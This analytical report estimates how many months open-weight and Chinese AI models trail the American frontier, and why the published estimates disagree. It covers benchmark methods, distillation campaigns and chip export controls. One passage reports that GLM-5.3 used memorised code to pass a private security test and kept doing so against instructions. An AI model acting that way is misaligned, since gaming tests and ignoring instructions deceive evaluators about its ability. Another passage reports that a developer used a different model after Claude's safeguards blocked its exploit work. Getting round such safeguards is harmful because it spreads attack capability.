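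The available independent measurement is less favourable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model and matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from its August launch gives January or February 2026, around the time of Opus 4.6 and well before Mythos Preview. The index combines several skills, so GLM-5.3 could be close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits and weaker elsewhere. Z.ai could also have tuned the model for ExploitBench. Only an outside run of ExploitBench, preferably with new vulnerabilities, could show which explanation is right.

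### The releases of autumn 2026

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai launched new models between September and November, but most of the evidence about these models comes from the companies and from general benchmarks.

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash with open weights on 9 September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) found that early outside evidence suggested a low cost for the model's performance, not a clear lead in ability. DeepSeek updated the model in October. In the company's internal tests, the update ranked between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, which would mean a match in about three months. *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the update scored 45 on the combined index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The model also did poorly on a test of whether it declines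 questions it can't answer correctly.

Moonshot followed in late October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming tasks, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for the model, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Opus 5.5. That would put it ahead of Astra after less than two months and almost level with Opus 5.5 after one. The gap is again much larger on the independent index. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

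Moonshot deliberately limited the model's cybersecurity capability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data because it did not want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. On Moonshot's internal test, the released model scored 81.0%, which was better than Kimi K3, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. If they are right, a test of the public model would understate what Moonshot can build.

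Z.ai published no benchmark results when it launched GLM-5.4 in November. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Z.ai offered the model only to subscribers and said it would publish the weights after further safety work, without giving a date. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after the model. Because of such delays, the same model can match an American release first as a Chinese model and only later, once its weights are published, as an open-weight one.

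DeepSeek V4.1 Pro had not officially launched by 8 November, when *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, suggested that DeepSeek was already quietly testing it behind the existing V4 Pro service. The evidence was one developer's private test, on which the service solved 32 of 50 problems, up from 24 for the August version. The higher score plausibly reflects a better model, but the test doesn't show which American release it had matched.

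At the start of December, outside observers still did not think China had matched Mythos Preview. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts a Chinese model "just as good within months", but it also puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. That lag would make them level with the best American models of mid-May, more than a month after Mythos Preview was announced. Both statements could be true if Chinese models had matched Mythos Preview's general ability but not its skill at cyberattacks, which is consistent with the results for Kimi K3.

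By then, Mythos Preview was no longer at the frontier in cyberattacks either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no route in that its designers had left open on purpose. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI plans to test other developers' models on it later.

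## Why do estimates of the average lag disagree?

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Four weeks later, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind. Other estimates range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things.

The table lists the main estimates. Those from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) use indexes published by Artificial Analysis. Mint reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate.

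| Source | Period or date | Follower | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | Open-weight models | Average over score levels | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Jan to May 2026 | Open-weight models | Average over days | 4 months, or 6 under a strict rule |
| CAISI | Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Age of the American model it equals | 8 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Open-weight models | Time to reach the same score | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
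| yaroslavvb | Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Lag on release day | 3.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | Chinese models | Difference in LiveBench score | 3% |
| Barry | Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Lag on Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Lag on 3 December | 3 months |

### How Epoch got three, four and six months

Epoch AI's first estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025. For every ECI score that both closed and open-weight models had reached, Epoch measured how much later the open-weight model reached it. The average lag was 3.5 months (reported as three in the headline), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, Epoch instead averaged the calendar lag over days. The average lag was four months, and the average capability gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11).

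The two figures don't show that open-weight models fell further behind, since the interval around the first easily includes four months. The figures also use different methods. The first averages matching times, which are usually longer than calendar lags, but it leaves out any gap that was still open in October 2025, which shortens the average. The earlier period also includes a stretch in 2024 when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's scores, so there was no gap.

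The result for 2026 depends on how close two scores must be to count as equal. Epoch draws random samples from its benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. If an open-weight model beats a closed one in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch counts it as having caught up. If the open-weight model's best estimate must instead be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

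The estimated lag for Kimi K2.6 depends on how large a score difference we treat as noise. Moonshot released the model on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch's May data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so by plain scores K2.6 was five months behind. If we treat that 1.9-point difference as noise, we count instead from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the record with 154.2, and the lag is 4.3 months. If we also ignore the 2.6 points between K2.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro, we count from the next record, on 5 February, and the lag is 2.4 months.

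The lenient rule makes the lag look shorter when Epoch has few results for an open-weight model. The fewer the results, the more the model's score varies between refits, and the more easily it counts as level with a better model.

### Why the calendar lag is shorter than the matching time

We read the calendar lag while the follower is still catching up, whereas a matching time runs until the follower has done so. Suppose the leader advances in equal steps at regular intervals, and the follower always needs longer than one interval to match a step. Then:

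average calendar lag = matching time − ½ × interval between steps

The average lag and the matching time would agree if the leader improved in tiny daily steps. The average lag falls further below the matching time as the steps become larger and rarer.

The capability gap gives a way to recover the matching time. Imagine plotting the leader's and the follower's best scores against time, as two staircases. We can add up the area between them day by day, using the gap in points, or score by score, using the time the follower took to reach each score. Both sums must give the same area. Over a long period in which the gap stays roughly stable, this means:

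average matching time ≈ average gap ÷ the frontier's gain per year

The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. The average matching time was therefore about seven months, with a range of six to nine months based on Epoch's interval for the gap.

The strict calendar lag leads to nearly the same answer. New records came about every five weeks in early 2026, so half an interval is two or three weeks, and adding that to six months gives a little over six and a half months. Five months of irregular releases is too little data for a precise check, but Epoch's four-month figure and a matching time of seven months can both describe the same models.

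The lag looks shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the Claude model it had matched had changed. yaroslavvb's figures, which are all for release days, range from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

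A lag also doesn't measure how far the frontier has moved above the follower's level. On yaroslavvb's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and was 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, a week before GLM-5.2. That release widened the gap in points but did not change GLM-5.2's lag.

### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and found it similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

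CAISI used item response theory to combine the results, with the ECI's equation but without a separate slope for each benchmark. It weighted the five subjects equally, and the benchmarks within each subject equally. On the resulting scale, where a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a task, V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260.

The individual results show where the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from. All scores are in per cent, and the last row averages three tests.

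| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 98 |

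V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the last six tests and lost on two, counting the three mathematics tests separately. That is close to what DeepSeek claimed. Almost all of the extra lag comes from the first three tests, which carry about half of the weight if we apply CAISI's weighting to these nine tests alone.

Critics objected that CAISI, a US government body, had developed two of those three tests, and that outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results. The third test, ARC-AGI-2, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation and shows the same pattern. CAISI drew the security puzzles from a university's training platform, so they are less secret than some critics assumed.

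Other critics pointed out that CAISI uses different settings from other testers. Its ARC-AGI-2 scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points below the Foundation's official ones, partly because it averages the tasks differently. These differences make it unsafe to mix CAISI's results with other testers' results, but they do not favour the American models. More seriously, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the security puzzles and estimated the rest of its score statistically. It also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, which could hold back a model that needs longer to reach an answer.

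CAISI's figure is also long because it measures the lag from GPT-5's release. If V4 Pro equalled GPT-5, it did so eight and a half months later. But on Epoch's index, no American model clearly improved on GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Counting from that release, the lag is only 5.2 months.

By July, CAISI's estimate of the lag had fallen to six months, for GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence of a trend, because CAISI had evaluated a different model on a changed set of tests. The July results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 Pro had done poorly.

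### Public and private tests

Developers can train on public benchmark questions, or very similar ones, more easily than on private ones. If open-weight developers train on public questions more than closed developers do, public benchmarks will understate the gap. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimate may be too low.

The broadest test of this idea is the comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open-weight model does. Across about 110 such pairs of crossings, the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January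 2025 and grew afterwards.

This method times completed matches, so its results should be longer than Epoch's calendar lags. The contrast between public and private tests is more informative, since both measure time the same way. But all three tests of reasoning are private, so the contrast could arise because open-weight models are weaker at reasoning rather than because they are better prepared for public tests. Some closed developers also had access to supposedly private material. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, which could have raised its scores and lengthened the gap on that test.

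Many of the benchmarks also lacked results for important models. Claude Opus 4.7 first judged whether a missing model would have changed a result, and people overruled it in several cases. A factor of two is therefore better read as a rough upper estimate of how much tuning matters.

In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Mythos Preview by 14 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test (75.3% against 89.6%), and by 38 points on PortBench, a private one (41.7% against 80.1%).

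Part of that contrast comes from the percentage scale, because there is less room to pull ahead near 100%. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.8 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.6 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench. The gap is still clearly larger on PortBench, the private test, but the contrast is smaller than in raw percentages. Rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, takes longer than repairing a reported fault, so some of the remaining contrast may reflect GLM-5.2's weakness at long tasks.

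A model can also use prior knowledge on a private test. Irregular, a security company, inserted vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model could compare the altered code with the original it remembered. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular told it not to. Irregular also saw closed models use memorised code, so it isn't clear that this makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller.

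### Hosting, unreleased models and nationality

Faulty hosting would push the estimates the other way, making open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers with private questions often run these models through outside companies that promise not to keep the data. If such a company sets a model up badly, the model's scores may drop slightly. This could explain some of the gap between public and private tests in the 17-benchmark comparison, because the problem mainly affects private tests.

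It is a poor explanation for GLM-5.2's results at CAISI, which ran the model on its own servers for both programming tests. CAISI used a compressed version of the model, apparently the same one Z.ai offers its customers. It checked the installation by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. But those tests involve short answers, so the check could have missed a fault that appears only in long tasks with tools.

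Unreleased models are another possible source of error, since Epoch's index has no score for Mythos Preview. That omission has little effect on the general average. GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 158.6 on Epoch's September scores, so Mythos Preview, at a rough estimate of 160, would have raised the frontier by about 1.5 points. GPT-5.5 Pro passed that level 16 days later with 161.7, so including Mythos Preview would add less than 0.2 points to the average gap over the 148 days of Epoch's analysis. It would not change the calendar lag, because closed models had passed the best open-weight models' level months earlier. Models that developers finish long before release could matter much more, because counting from completion would start the lag earlier.

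Many reports also treat open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones. For example, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* presents a Mozilla estimate for open-weight models as a gap between the US and China. This usually made little difference to the estimated lag in 2025 and 2026. Limiting the 17-benchmark comparison to Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same results from July 2024 onward. Before Meta released Llama 3.1 that month, the lag was notably larger for Chinese open-weight models than for open-weight models overall.

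The substitution fails for American open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best of these in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The substitution could also fail for China if more Chinese developers keep their best models closed, as Z.ai did at first with GLM-5.4.

### Why "3% behind" is not a number of months

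Bloomberg Intelligence compared Chinese and American models on LiveBench, a general benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, a gap of about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The report's analyst, Robert Lea, concluded that China's progress casts doubt on whether American technological supremacy will last.

We can't convert that 3% into months without knowing when an American model first scored 81.1 on the same version of the test, because the same lag produces very different percentages on different tests. The table uses the ECI's S-curve to show this for a follower that is always 8 points, or about seven months, behind. The slopes are those of two real benchmarks, and each figure is the follower's shortfall as a percentage of the leader's score.

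| Benchmark slope | Leader scores 50% | Leader scores 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (ARC-AGI) | 69% | 12% |
| 0.08 (WeirdML) | 31% | 3% |

A follower could therefore go from 31% behind to 3% behind on one test without catching up by a single day, if both models approach the maximum score. Bloomberg's falling percentages could reflect real catching up, a test that was becoming too easy, or both.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench despite being only 3% behind, which suggests that the leading models have similar scores on that test. On the Artificial Analysis index, an updated version of the same model scored 45 in October, 22% below Claude Opus 5.5's score of 58. The LiveBench gap also looks larger if we compare the points each model lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's.

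On a test where models are improving fast, by contrast, a short lag can produce a large gap in scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. At that average pace, a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 36 percentage points.

Saturated tests can also distort estimates expressed in months. If every recent model scores about 95%, a follower can appear to match the newest closed model as soon as it reaches that level, however far behind it is on harder work. For this reason, Cloutier and colleagues chose different tests for each era.

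### Which figure answers which question

Someone deciding whether to wait for an open-weight equivalent of a new closed model needs to know how long matching takes. In early 2026 it took about seven months on the ECI, and the private tests suggest it could take longer for unfamiliar work. The seven-month figure is based on past matches, and an unusually large jump may take longer to match.

The calendar lag is how long customers of closed models have had access to a better model than any open-weight one. It averaged four to six months in early 2026, and was about three months in December on the index Raschka used. The change may come from the index as much as from the models. A user who wants to know how much worse an open-weight model is today needs the capability gap or, better, a test on the task they need done.

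CAISI's estimates of eight months in April and six in June are the most direct comparison between countries, because CAISI selects models by nationality and includes private tests. They apply to the best models CAISI had tested and measure the lag from the release of an American model of similar ability.

A government worried about cyberattacks should start with the six to seven months that Barry reports for GLM-5.3. That estimate is based on an Epoch AI index that mostly measures whether a model can exploit known weaknesses. Open-weight models may be no further behind in cyberattacks than in other areas, because this lag is close to the strict figure of six months, although it is much longer than Epoch's general figure of four. The lag also varies with the kind of attack. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven on a long simulated attack.

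None of these lags shows whether a model is already capable enough to do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

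## How do followers catch up, and what slows them?

A follower can learn how the leader made its advance, hire people who know, wait until training becomes cheaper, train on the leader's outputs, or obtain more chips. How much each helps depends on what produced the jump. Followers can learn a new training method from a few pages of text, but they need chips for a very large training run even when they know how to do it. Good training data is somewhere in between, because a follower can extract some of it from the leader's product.

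### Published research and proof that a method works

When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, rivals learned that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked. OpenAI didn't publish the recipe, but knowing which approach works saves time. Suppose a lab has ten promising ideas, one of which works, and needs two months to test each. If it tests them in random order, it will take eleven months on average to find the right one, but only two if a rival's announcement points to it.

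DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic took about four to five months to match o1-preview. That is only a rough guide to how fast a new method can be copied, because they may not have started from scratch. DeepSeek then released R1's parameters and a paper on how it trained the model, so later followers could start from a method known to work.

Papers help rivals less when a jump comes from scale. Researchers knew before GPT-4 that larger training runs produced better models, but most rivals lacked the chips and the experience with runs that large. Open-weight models took 16 to 21 months to catch up. Claude Mythos Preview may combine both cases. Rivals learned what level was reachable but not how to reach it, because Anthropic published none of the research behind the model.

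### Staff who change firms

People hired from a competitor may know which experiments failed, how to keep a large training run stable, or which data made a difference, details that papers often leave out. This knowledge is most useful for copying a new method or a data recipe, though it can also prevent expensive mistakes in a large run. Companies in California can rarely stop employees from joining a competitor, although trade-secret law limits what those employees may take with them. The new employer still has to rebuild the software, then train and test a model, so catching up this way probably takes at least several months.

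Meta's experience is a rough test of how much hiring helps a company catch up. In the summer of 2025, it hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, including some who had worked on o1. About a year later, at the end of July 2026, its best model was still more than seven months behind the frontier, though it might have been further behind without those hires.

### Cheaper training

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A follower with less compute than the leader can therefore wait until the leader's model becomes affordable:

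months of waiting = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly efficiency factor)

The efficiency factor is how many times less compute it takes to get the same result after a year. If the factor is three, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 25 months to match the leader's result. If it is six, the follower needs 15 months. These efficiency improvements make older models easier to match, but they don't bring the follower closer to the newest model, because the leader benefits from them too.

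Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 seems to have come much sooner than this allows. It nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on less than a tenth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Efficiency alone could explain that only if the compute needed fell more than a hundredfold a year.

Part of the explanation may be that compute is a loose guide to ability and that Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot may also have found better methods. Z.ai claims something similar for GLM-5.4, saying the 750-billion-parameter model performs like models with two to three trillion parameters, roughly three to four times its size. But Z.ai published no benchmark results at the launch.

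The other possible explanation is distillation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". DeepSeek is widely said to have spent $5.6 million on training its V3 model. American agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The figure also covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments.

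### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The developer collects many prompts of the kind it wants the student to handle, such as programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any of the teacher's reasoning it can see. It then removes bad answers, for example by running the code and keeping only programs that work.

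The student learns to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce this quantity:

loss = −average of ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

If the student model gives the teacher model's next token a probability of 10%, the loss for that token is 2.3, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 90%. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new problems and the teacher can grade the attempts.

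A company that distils its own model can train on the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible token, which carry far more information than the text alone. An outsider usually gets only the text, so written-out reasoning is especially valuable. The reasoning behind a one-number answer to a mathematics problem can show hundreds of steps. American developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning partly for this reason.

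Distillation therefore works best for copying an advance that came from better training data. It can also pass on much of the benefit of a new method, since a student model can learn to reason from transcripts even if its developer never reproduced the teacher's training. It is a poor substitute for a larger training run. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that foreign companies using distillation cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

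Distillation can also start quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the Chinese developer MiniMax turned its campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But distillation can't start until the follower has access to the model. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the general public.

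### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges.

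In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies consider distillation a core part of several companies' strategy and say it has narrowed the gap with American models and cut research and computing costs. They also say the Chinese government likely knew, but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence for this inference.

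Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out two days later and gives counts for five companies. The last column shows each count divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
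| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The counts add up to about 190 million, or about 206 million with those from February. Alibaba accounts for four fifths of the September total, but the periods differ so much that the totals are misleading. DeepSeek's daily average over its two weeks was about half of Alibaba's.

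The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help build its training systems.

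Some of the agencies' claims fit the release dates better than others. They say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out 37 days after Fable 5. That is possible if Moonshot added the data late in training, although Anthropic says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to its Opus models. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's campaign helped train V3 and R1. But most of the teacher models they list for DeepSeek, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after both and could only have contributed to later updates. Only the listed versions of GPT-4 are old enough to have helped train the original V3 and R1.

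Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. In July it told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusations in October.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, and Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on them. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. That supports the claim that the practice is common, but it doesn't confirm the scale or show that the companies got the answers by fraud.

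### How many months does distillation save?

No good public measurement exists to answer this question. Anthropic says its own experiments found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figure. The agencies claim that distillation narrowed the gap, but neither SecureWorld nor ExecutiveGov reports by how many months.

A useful experiment would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on data from a stronger teacher model and one on data that cost the same to produce in-house. Dividing the difference in their ECI scores by the frontier's usual monthly gain would express that difference in months of progress.

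Z.ai's work on cyberattacks is the most suggestive case so far. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai built security puzzles from public data on software flaws and had another American developer's top model solve them, after first trying Claude Fable and giving up because of its safeguards. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. But the puzzles would also have been useful for ordinary reinforcement learning, so even if the score is right, we can't attribute the whole gain to the other model's solutions.

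Another possible source of evidence is what happens when the supply of data shrinks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early signs that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company measures this in reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Even a cut of that size may leave enough exchanges to be useful. If Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90%, it would still collect about 15 million in three months, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Followers can also switch to another teacher model, as Moonshot has reportedly done.

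Ahmed estimates that the lag of Chinese models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if distillation becomes even harder. Taken literally, this implies that distillation shortens the lag by 3–6 months. But he doesn't explain how he arrived at 9 months, and he also discusses chip shortages and a change in the index he uses to compare models, either of which could widen the measured gap.

### Chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented

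To copy a jump that came from a larger training run, a follower needs chips more than anything else. A shortage of chips also limits the other routes, because testing a published idea and training on another model's answers both take compute. A company can rent capacity within weeks or months if a data centre has it to spare, but building a domestic chip industry takes many years.

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary with what they count. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that argues for tighter controls, cites two. The first, based on the companies' product plans, projects that Huawei's chips would supply 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The second, from a separate study, projects that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

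Neither figure is the current ratio between the two countries. The 4% implies that Nvidia produces 25 times as much as Huawei, but Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese developers use many of its chips. In the other direction, the comparison leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon make. The elevenfold ratio describes a future in which policy has changed.

The chips also differ in quality. Ahmed compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. In the low-precision arithmetic used to run models, the Nvidia chip is 25 times as fast (50 quadrillion operations a second against 2 quadrillion). It has twice the memory and moves data in and out of that memory about five times as fast.

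Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall with American chips. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. This was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

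Executives at leading Chinese labs have named a shortage of compute as a main constraint. One, whose company runs large data centres, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic doesn't name these executives, and they would have reason to exaggerate the shortage if they hoped to get more chips. But Anthropic notes that the people in China who call the export controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who have an incentive to play the shortage down.

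A US Commerce Department rule of 19 November targets rented computing. It requires a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing services outside the United States above a threshold equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That threshold still allows substantial training runs. At 40% of their maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Epoch estimates that Moonshot needed fewer than that for the final training of Kimi K2.5. A run the size of GPT-5's would take the same 750 chips about seven years.

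### Can efficiency make up for scarce chips?

Chinese developers have matched American models in four to nine months despite having far fewer chips, which seems to suggest that better algorithms can substitute for compute. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that better algorithms multiply the value of compute without replacing it. It also argues that finding them takes many experiments, so the side with more chips finds more improvements.

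The waiting-time formula gives a wait of 26 months for a company with an elevenfold disadvantage in compute if efficiency triples each year, and 16 months if it rises sixfold. This range overlaps with the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks America could secure by closing off both distillation and access to chips. The formula assumes that each side's largest training run is proportional to its total compute, so a Chinese company that put most of its chips into a single run could have a shorter wait.

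The record doesn't yet settle the argument, because Chinese developers were improving their algorithms, renting American chips and distilling American models at the same time. DeepSeek may provide a cleaner test because, according to Ahmed, it is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If its next large models keep pace on domestic hardware, the case for efficiency becomes much stronger.

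### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The main evidence that followers are slowing down is a Reuters article of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Reuters relied on anonymous sources with knowledge of the companies. GSMinfo repeats the article's claims about both companies, and Ahmed repeats its report of Z.ai's delay, so neither independently confirms it.

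Two of these sources said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed attributes the existing delay to reduced access to chips, whereas Reuters linked the chip rule only to a possible further delay.

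Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, six months apart. According to one source, the company expects the interval to grow to twelve months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing capacity, because capacity inside China could not replace what it lost. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of in January.

At its recent pace, the frontier would rise about seven ECI points in six extra months. Moonshot could recover some of that with smaller updates, such as October's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It may not lose all its overseas capacity, and it is trying to rent more in Europe. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. But it has dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a report by The Information that Reuters cites.

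Moonshot's forecast that its release interval will double is evidence that efficiency can't fully replace chips, since the company would otherwise have no reason to expect a slowdown. However, the forecast rests on one person's account.

### Telling a chip shortage from a data shortage

The timing suggests that the November rule had not caused GLM-5.5's delay by the time Reuters published its article, a week after the rule took effect. Companies already renting out computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences. Anthropic had reported its sharp cut in harvested data more than a month before the article. But Z.ai could have been short of chips before the rule, and some data centres may have stopped serving Chinese customers early. Ahmed cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity.

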